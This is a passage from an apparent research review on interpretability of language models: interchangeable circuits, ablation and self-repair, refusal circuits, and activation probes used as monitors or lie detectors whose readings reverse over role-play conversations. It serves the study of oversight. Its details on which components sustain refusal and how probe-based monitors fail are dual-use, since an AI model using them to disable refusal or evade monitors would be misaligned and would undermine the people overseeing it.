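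The circuits differ mostly in how their components are connected, and much less in which components they include. Each circuit used about 70% of the model's components, and these sets overlapped by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes.

The circuits a search finds can differ more when they have to reproduce less of the model's behavior. With another method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some circuits are therefore interchangeable only because the test is so easy to pass.

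### A circuit with three connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran 20 searches with the overlap penalty, and all 20 circuits shared 11 connections. Those 11 alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The researchers then trimmed them to a circuit with three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

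They argue that even this core isn't essential. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing. This is strange because the three form a chain, so removing one already stops anything from passing along it. Removing a second must lower accuracy by changing what other parts of the model receive.

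Removing all three from the circuits they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded the three found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately on prompts where the correct name comes first and prompts where it comes second, still excluding the three, they found small circuits that worked well. They conclude that the core looks essential only if we treat the two name orders as one task. A simpler explanation may be that splitting the task allowed a shortcut. If the correct name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name, without detecting which name appears twice.

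### Why there might be so many

Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a proof that such pairs should be common. They assume that a circuit's effect on the output is the sum of the separate effects of its connections. There are far more ways to choose connections than there are distinguishable sums, so some circuits must have nearly the same effect.

For example, there are 252 ways to choose a circuit of five connections from ten. If we round each circuit's effect on one prompt to one of 100 values, at least two circuits must have the same value. If enough circuits share a value, some pair of them must also have few connections in common. If both circuits in that pair change the model's output by less than half its lead for the right answer, both still give that answer.

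But circuits have to agree on many prompts. With two prompts there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of values, so 252 circuits no longer guarantee a match. The proof uses one connection for each head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 connections and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each prompt at least doubles the number of combinations, so the guarantee fails for any test set of 156 prompts or more. The experiments suggest that matching pairs may still exist, but the counting argument doesn't prove that they must.

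The proof's other assumptions are also demanding. It assumes that effects add up, which isn't generally true when one connection feeds another. It also has to assume that the circuits' outputs stay close to the intact model's, because two circuits that match each other could both be wrong. The proof shows why good circuits might come in dissimilar pairs, if there are many good circuits.

### Checking every explanation

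In very small networks, researchers can count the explanations instead of estimating their number. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in it.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all, where an interpretation is a way to label the circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" describe the same function with different intermediate steps.

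They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. An algorithm passed if changing its intermediate values had the same effect as changing the matching activations. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 placements, so even a test based on interventions did not single out one algorithm or location.

The count of 85 includes circuits that differ only by an idle extra connection, so there are fewer than 85 independent routes. The result still shows that the usual criteria can't identify one explanation, even with unlimited searching.

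As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. As with the name-choosing circuits, the number fell when there was more to explain, in this case when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, up to about four.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation always needs to be unique. For someone who only wants to control the model, an explanation that predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough. That standard is reasonable, but the predictions have to hold for the interventions that person will actually make. Two circuits can agree on every ordinary prompt and still give opposite predictions about the effect of removing a particular head.

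### From interchangeable circuits to degeneracy

It is tempting to go from these results to the claim that language models are degenerate in the way brains are. The argument needs four premises:

1. Two circuits with few connections in common can each do the task alone.
2. Both operate in the intact model, in the same way as they do alone.
3. Either is enough there, so the model can lose one and still do the task.
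4. They differ in structure and are not duplicates, which would make them redundant rather than degenerate.

The two GPT-2 circuits are good evidence that different circuits can each do the same job alone, although both may depend on the 96 connections they share. They differ in their wiring and in how it is spread across the layers, so they are not duplicates.

The evidence suggests that the second circuit cannot replace the first in the intact model. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. The 96 connections the circuits share may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is inactive. In either case, the second circuit would not be an independent way to do the task.

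The search method itself partly causes this failure. Its completeness term penalises any circuit whose removal leaves the model able to do the task. If GPT-2 did have two independent routes, removing one would leave the other working, so the search would reject both. A method with this term is therefore poorly suited to finding the kind of degeneracy that lets a patient keep reading after a stroke.

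Chen, Jin and colleagues say that their circuits are already active when the intact model runs normally, unlike backups that take over after damage. But a circuit that works in isolation isn't necessarily active in the intact model. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about their own circuits. They conclude that searches are unstable and that several minimal circuits can be equivalent, but they describe degeneracy in the model itself as consistent with their data, not demonstrated.

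### Can a mask create the circuit it finds?

The main objection to all this is that a search can assemble a working circuit from parts that the model never uses together. Choosing a mask, meaning which connections to switch off, is itself a kind of training, and it can work even on networks with random weights, which have learned no mechanism. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that an untrained network, which should recognise about 10% of handwritten digits, reached 86% with a well-chosen mask and all its weights set to the same magnitude. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports masks that let a random network match an ordinary trained one, and *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) extended the approach to transformers.

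*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a similar failure in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The paper recommends also running an interpretability method on a randomised copy of the network. If the overlap penalty produced equally small and accurate circuits in that copy, the circuits found in GPT-2 would be evidence about the search rather than about GPT-2.

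The three-connection circuit gives the objection some support. Wang and colleagues, who described the best-known circuit for this task, found that head 10.7 normally suppresses the correct name. The three-connection circuit omits the inputs that guide the head's attention, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. A head that suppresses the names it attends to would then suppress the repeated name twice as much as the correct one, leaving the correct name ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

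*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learning masks also tends to produce much smaller circuits than attribution does. This could be because mask learning is a better search method, or because it allows more freedom to create a new circuit.

But the objection doesn't explain everything. ACDC doesn't train a mask, yet when Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which it examined the heads, its circuits averaged 353 connections and shared only 174. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used ACDC, and removing any one of their 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, so those circuits contain something necessary for the model's performance. The objection weakens the claim that a model has several complete mechanisms much more than the claim that one mechanism has several adequate descriptions.

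### What each view predicts

Ablation can separate these possibilities. Suppose circuits A and B can each make the invented model refuse the break-in request with everything else switched off. The researcher now removes them from the full model, leaving any shared connections in place. The figures are invented probabilities of refusal:

| Connections removed | Two working routes, either sufficient | One mechanism, described in two ways | Circuits assembled by the search |
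|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only those unique to A | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Only those unique to B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Both sets | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

If A and B are two working routes, the model can still do the job when only one is removed, but not when both are. If they are partial descriptions of one mechanism, removing either one does damage. If they are artifacts of the search, removing them should do no more harm than removing the same number of random connections of the same kinds. Real cases may be mixtures, since a circuit assembled by the search can include a few connections the model needs.

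A model might also keep working without A because B becomes active only once A is removed. The researcher therefore has to check what B was doing before the ablation. One way is to replace the values on B's connections with those from a harmless request, first with A intact and then with A removed.

The search for A and B should omit the completeness term, for the reason above, and include both harmful and harmless requests.

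### How far this applies to refusal

The models in these experiments range from a handful of neurons to 1.4 billion parameters, and the language tasks have one correct next word. Larger models may allow more interchangeable circuits, because the number of explanations grew with width in the tiny networks, and the share of a circuit's connections common to all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest Pythia model to 27% in the largest. But a large model also uses its components for far more tasks, and adding tasks reduced the number of explanations in the tiny networks. Nobody can extrapolate from these trends to refusal with much confidence.

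Differences between circuits are not always harmless. When Rai and colleagues tested models with seven and eight billion parameters, some circuits clearly failed on other variants of the same task.

Refusal is probably more prone to this problem than the name task in one respect, because a model can refuse in many different words, which makes a test that checks only whether it refused easy to pass. Requiring a circuit to match the full model's next-word probabilities, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, would rule out more of the alternatives.

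The mask objection also applies to the refusal circuit that Yu and colleagues found, because they trained their on/off switches in much the same way. The small subnetwork that gave no harmful replies might be one of many, or might not work that way inside the full model. Their removal result is stronger, since refusal collapsed on a new benchmark. Even so, a search that rewards breaking refusal can return any set of components whose removal breaks it. Adding an overlap penalty to that search would show whether removing a largely different set also breaks refusal. If it did, refusal would depend on both sets, and neither could make up for the loss of the other.

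## What an ablation shows when other components compensate

In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three does little harm to the model's answers, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, start copying the name instead. This 2022 discovery gave rise to the idea that one part of a language model can compensate for the loss of another within a single pass.

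Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this compensation using the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.) Without the three name movers, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups account for part of the compensation. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because other components adjusted in response.

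Ablating one head at a time can therefore underestimate the importance of both the name movers and their backups. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank heads by how much more damage the second ablation does. This ranking placed a backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But across several groups of heads, the ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

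McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated a whole attention layer, a later one contributed more than before. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so the effect must have another possible cause.

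### How much of the loss comes back

Measuring compensation requires two numbers for the same head. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct token through the residual stream, ignoring anything that later components do with its output. The total effect is how far the logit really moves when a researcher ablates the head and lets the later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the gap between them as self-repair:

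self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. Ablating the head removes this effect, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues found that compensation restored about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where it was strongest. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

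Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects. A few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if compensation hides half of their effect. This is less reassuring for the name task, where removing all three main heads reduces the margin by only a tenth.

### Repair without a replacement

Self-repair can appear even when no other component takes over the ablated component's role. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the first, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

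Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues found that it made up almost all of the response to ablations at layer 23 of 32, while other attention layers contributed more after ablations in earlier layers. A few neurons often do much of the repair on a given token, but which neurons do so varies between tokens. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda found that no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

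Some self-repair is just arithmetic. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

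With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, ablation changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into parts that add up exactly:

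fall in margin = direct contribution removed − release of suppression − response of other components − normalisation

Release of suppression is anti-erasure by heads that lower the score of whichever name the model is about to choose. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the name task led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, all the other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

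### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. These are the approximate results, in logits, for the smallest and largest:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair from weaker suppression | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Repair from other components and normalisation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
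| Fall in margin | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model did slightly better after the ablation, while in the largest, three quarters of the damage remained. This is partly because the small model's suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits before the ablation, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so the small model had more suppression to lose.

This seems to conflict with Roll and colleagues' finding that a model with seven billion parameters tolerated single lesions better than smaller ones did. But they damaged one component at a time, regardless of how much it contributed, and a single component probably contributes less in a larger model. Size also can't be the only factor. In a related test on Pythia-6.9B, other components made up for about a third of the loss, well below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of about the same size. The tasks were different,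 and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers.

### A reaction to damage, or a standing balance

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components always counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. In their view, an ablation only removes the signal these components were counteracting, so self-repair is not a reaction to damage.

They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of values and measured what later units, such as neurons, contributed. The results fell roughly on a straight line:

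contribution = *a* + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core neurons' signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when the neurons take their values from the opposite statement. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. A unit with *a* = 1.2 and γ = −0.6 contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.2 when the signal is gone, so an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that switched on in response.

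Of the 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task also followed such a line, all seven with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well, because their backup heads were already contributing before the ablation and contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers.

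The evidence comes mostly from one task at one token, and from units that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. The straight line also stops fitting when λ is far below −1. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. This may not contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because swapping a neuron's value for its value on a matched statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head's output usually does.

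### When an ablation overstates importance

Compensation makes components look less important than they are, but the choice of replacement value can make them look more important. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Zeroing them cut the answer margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also mattered on ten new questions. These results would usually suggest that the neurons help recall capitals, but the margin hardly changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions.

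The reason is that the activations were almost the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Later layers depend on this near-constant input, and zeroing removes it. The neurons affect the answer, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about any particular capital.

Wang and colleagues had avoided zero ablation for this reason. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that the head is outputting a name, but not which name.

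Zeroing a neuron can even insert the wrong signal. Suppose its activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The neutral value is then 2. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is further from neutral than the false statement's λ = −1. If the two activations are 3 and 2.5, zero corresponds to λ = −11. Zeroing the neuron would then give the later layers a strong signal for "false" instead of removing the neuron's signal.

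In many models, it makes little difference whether an ablation replaces activations with zero or with their mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods across grammatical tasks. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often are not. Checking the averages is an easy way to tell whether zero is a reasonable choice. Li and Subramani also mention optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant harms the model's predictions least.

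Resampling, like any patching, misses whatever stays the same across the prompts. Yavuz's neurons might help the model answer any two-option question, which resampling between such questions would not reveal. Similarly, copying head 14.3's output from one burglary request into another would change very little. Only a comparison with a harmless request, such as the one about painting, tests whether the head helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

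### Testing every subset

Yavuz's other experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate name above the correct answer. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

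Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping groups that could each change the answer alone.

These groups are not backups of each other, because disturbing only one of them changes the answer.

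Simple addition can explain this. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 logits, and patching any one of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Any five neurons are then enough to change the answer, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4 logits, the change takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The measured effects were close to additive, and separate groups existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.)

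The number of component sets that can change an answer therefore depends partly on how close the model already was to giving a different answer. A search on borderline requests could find many small sets that break refusal, even if the model has no spare mechanism for refusing.

### Damage at a distance in brains

An injury to one part of the brain can disrupt other parts that it didn't damage. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, Constantin von Monakow began using the term diaschisis for this in 1902. He thought that function could return passively as the effect wore off. *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that brain imaging has since shown reduced activity in intact regions connected to the site of a stroke.

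Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that the same problem can mislead experimenters. When they temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats and a region called Nif in songbirds, the animals' learned movements and songs deteriorated badly. Yet animals recover these skills on their own after permanent lesions to the same areas. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains the songbird result. Silencing Nif disturbed activity in a downstream area, and the behaviour returned once that area had adjusted. The temporary deficit made Nif look more important for singing than it was.

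Zeroing Yavuz's neurons may have done similar harm by removing an input that later layers normally always receive. A model's weights are fixed, so it can't adapt to the loss, and the effect remains like that of temporary silencing. Replacing the missing output with a typical value is the closest thing to letting the model recover.

Brains, like language models, can compensate immediately. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where the animals received cocaine. Other hippocampal cells that had been quiet immediately became active. They didn't simply do the same job, because the animals later lost their preference for the place. Finding that new cells, or heads, have become active is therefore not enough to show that the original function has survived.

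### Recovery through further training

Backup heads compensate within a single pass, using the model's existing weights. A model can also recover after further training, which changes the weights. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) studied the second kind of recovery in DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. Kapelko aimed to remove deception, defined as giving a false answer to a prompt that requires one.

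In each of ten cycles, Kapelko used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were much more active on deceptive statements than on true ones, removed up to 50 of them, and then trained the model for five rounds on deceptive statements alone. A "deception score" based on the features' activity fell after each removal and recovered during the training. Over the ten cycles, the model became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 41.5 to 56.5.

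Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network, which regenerates it by other routes. The experiment can't establish this, because training on deceptive statements would teach a model to produce them even if the removal had erased the ability. The score also excludes features that Kapelko has already removed, so removing the highest-scoring ones would tend to lower it whether or not the model's answers changed. And perplexity rose mainly during the training, so the training alone may have damaged the model.

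Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features would have been a useful control. Another would be to run the same training without removing anything. A researcher looking for the kind of compensation that Wang and colleagues found would have to test the model's answers after the removal and before any training.

### What a null result and a positive result support

If a model still refuses after a component is ablated, the refusal didn't depend on that component's normal output, at least for the prompts and replacement output tested. This is enough to predict what the ablated model will do, but it doesn't show that the component was inactive in the intact model.

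On the invented prescription request, ablating head 14.3 leaves the probability of refusal at 0.90, because head 19.6 becomes active. The researcher can repeat the ablation while holding head 19.6 at its output from the intact run. If the probability then falls to 0.30, head 14.3 was contributing to the refusal and head 19.6 compensated for its loss. If it stays at 0.90, some other component may be compensating, and the researcher can then look for heads whose ablation lowers the probability of refusal more when head 14.3 is also ablated.

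If refusal collapses instead, the rest of the model could not compensate for what the ablation changed. That is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't identify the component's function. The ablation may have removed information about the request, or a constant that later layers need for many tasks. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, makes the same point about patients, in whom locating the damage behind a symptom is not the same as locating a function.

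Changing what replaces the head's output helps separate these possibilities. If refusal collapses when head 14.3's output is set to zero but survives when it is replaced with the head's output on a closely matched harmless request, the head was probably supplying something that both requests share. If refusal collapses in both cases, the model needs something in the head's output that differs between the two requests to refuse. Tests of other abilities would then show whether the damage is confined to refusal. Further training could change either result, because it changes the weights that determine how the rest of the model responds.

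## What a fixed probe reads as the context changes

A monitor can fail even if it reads the right component, because that component's activity may mean something different in another context. For example, an alarm triggered by head 14.3 would flag a harmless request to summarise a news report about a burglary.

Most monitors that read activations are probes. A developer trains a probe on one collection of texts, sets a score threshold for raising an alarm, and applies the same probe and threshold to everything the model processes later. This works only if a given score means the same thing in conversations that are very different from the training texts.

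### A factuality direction that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for factual accuracy. They put together yes/no questions, about half of which had "yes" as the right answer. They gave each question to Gemma 3 27B twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its weights define a direction, and an answer's score is its position along that direction.

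They summarise the scores for a set of questions as a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

Suppose the question is "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and the classifier gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the classifier labels the wrong answer as correct.

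The first test used a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples of wrong answers. The direction had been fitted on questions with no preceding text, where it cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers. The margin between the two shrank after the announcement, and after the examples the incorrect answers scored higher than the correct ones. A direction for ethical answers, fitted the same way, also reversed.

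The direction may never have represented factuality. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so a direction for the expected answer would look the same as one for the true answer unless a prompt made the two answers differ. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that it had to pick out the true answer whether or not the model was inverting its replies.

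They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points they tested generic questions, mostly basic science, and questions relevant to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

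The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions but became negative for the relevant questions in both conversations. The same thing happened when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation instead of reading a script.

Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to read partly by how well it handled generic questions in these same conversations, so some of the stability on those questions results from that choice. But other layers gave similar results once factuality could be read from them at all. The consciousness result also depends on treating "No" as the correct answer to a question that philosophers still argue about. The chakras conversation is better evidence because its answers are less ambiguous.

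### Roles, stories and steering

In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. Scores switched back and forth as the model took each side, which suggests that the scores depend on the role the model is playing.

Stories changed the scores much less than conversations did. After the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for questions about that civilisation hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name shifted them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because a story is openly fictional, while in a conversation the model appears to have made the claims itself. But the stories came in a single exchange and the conversations built up over several, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's role. The argument between two copies is more convincing because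 the scores changed from one message to the next.

Later turns in a conversation can also partly undo a role the model has taken on. Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the earlier replies and the model criticises them. The margin for questions about chakras rose but didn't become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A probe's readings can therefore get worse while the model's behaviour stays the same.

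The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. Qwen3-14B showed the same reversal on opposite day. It couldn't be tested on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52% of those questions correctly to begin with.

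The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, at the token before the answer, to predict whether the right answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, the effect hardly changed. A developer who tested the steering only in that conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in long conversations.

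Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so the study covers only a few conversations and concepts. The factuality scores come from a token where the answer has already been given, so they can't show that the direction helps cause the answer. The steering experiment doesn't show this either, because it uses a different direction at a different token. Lampinen and colleagues also note that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing.

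### Did the probe fail?

That depends on what the probe is for. Gemma's own answers changed along with the scores, as these accuracy figures show:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Facts about the model | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not reported |
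| Chakras | 78% | not reported | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, and the direction tended to classify the wrong answers as factual. Someone could have relied on it to predict what the model would say, but anyone using it as a lie detector would have accepted the false claims the model was making in that conversation.

But the direction doesn't simply follow the model's answers. On opposite day, Gemma got 88% of the general questions wrong, and the refitted direction was trained to pick out the true answers anyway. The direction may track what the current character believes, which would explain both results. Someone playing opposite day knows the truth and says the reverse, whereas a believer in chakras is sincere. If so, the probe works correctly but has the wrong label. Lampinen and colleagues also favour an explanation based on role-play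 and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge has changed.

A more mundane explanation is that the classifier learned a direction that works in the two contexts it was trained on and fails in a third. We could distinguish between these explanations by having the model play a swindler who sells bracelets as an arthritis cure, knowing they are useless. As the model delivers the sales pitch, the classifier should label it false if the direction tracks what the character believes, and true if the direction follows the model's answers in any context except opposite day.

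A researcher could also test whether the model still distinguishes true from false claims about chakras elsewhere in its activations by training a new probe on many role-plays and testing it on one it hadn't seen. If the new probe worked, the remedy would be more varied training data. Training without labels is unlikely to help. Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions without using labeled answers. After a long conversation, the directions it found often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

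Monitoring a model in real use is also harder than the margin suggests, because the monitor can score only the answer that the model gave. During the consciousness conversation, correct and incorrect answers both shifted somewhat towards the "non-factual" side. If the correct answer's score fell from 3 to −1 and the incorrect answer's from −2 to −6, the margin would still be 5, but a monitor that flags every score below zero would now flag the correct answer too.

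### Methods that treat each token separately

A linear probe applies the same weights at every token, whatever came before. Sparse autoencoders also handle each token separately, and Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examine what this assumes. An autoencoder's training minimises

sum over tokens of (reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features)

This sum does not connect the features at one token with those at the next. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that features at different tokens are independent and that each token can be represented with about the same number of them.

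Activations in the two language models examined don't fit either assumption. Their intrinsic dimension, a rough measure of how many concepts are needed to describe them, rises steadily through a text. The previous 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in the activation at a given token. If an autoencoder allows too few features to describe these activations, it can assign different sets of features to two nearly identical activations. A researcher could then see the active features change from token to token even though the model's state had barely changed. The factuality direction had the opposite problem, because its label stayed the same while its meaning changed.

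As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into two parts:

activation = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

This method splits activations into a predictable part and a new part, and only the new part has to be sparse. In Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders did. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slow-changing component of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary autoencoders. In chat transcripts, the predictable part also separated the user's words from the assistant's much more clearly than ordinary autoencoders did.

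A role that builds up over a conversation presumably changes slowly, so the predictable part is a sensible place to look for it. This is still a guess, because Lubana and colleagues tested stories, ambiguous sentences, artificial word sequences and chats, but not roles. The case against ordinary autoencoders is also weaker than it sounds. The independence assumption affects how an autoencoder is trained, but its input activation already contains information from earlier tokens, and the similarity of 0.35 shows that the autoencoder picks up some of it.

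### Drift in the brain

Neuroscientists who decode brain activity have a related problem. Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues (2017) recorded the same neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for weeks while the mice ran a familiar virtual maze. The mice still did the task well, but which neurons carried information about the maze gradually changed. A decoder, the equivalent of a probe, therefore can't rely on the same neurons indefinitely. Michael Rule, Timothy O'Leary and Harvey (2019) discussed how behaviour can stay the same despite this representational drift. Other brain areas may be unaffected by much of the change, or they may keep adjusting to it.

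The reversals in Gemma differ from the drift in the mice, whose brains changed while their task stayed the same. The text changed but Gemma's weights didn't, so asking the same question in a new conversation brings back the original score. The reversals more closely resemble the remapping of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular spot. These cells can become active at different spots when the animal enters another room, then at the old ones again when it goes back.

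A neuroscientist can correct for drift by recalibrating a decoder every morning, but recalibrating a probe on a schedule doesn't help when the change happens halfway through a conversation. The probe's developer has to fit it on many kinds of conversation from the start. Further training does cause something like drift in a model, because it changes the weights, and a probe fitted to the old version may no longer work.

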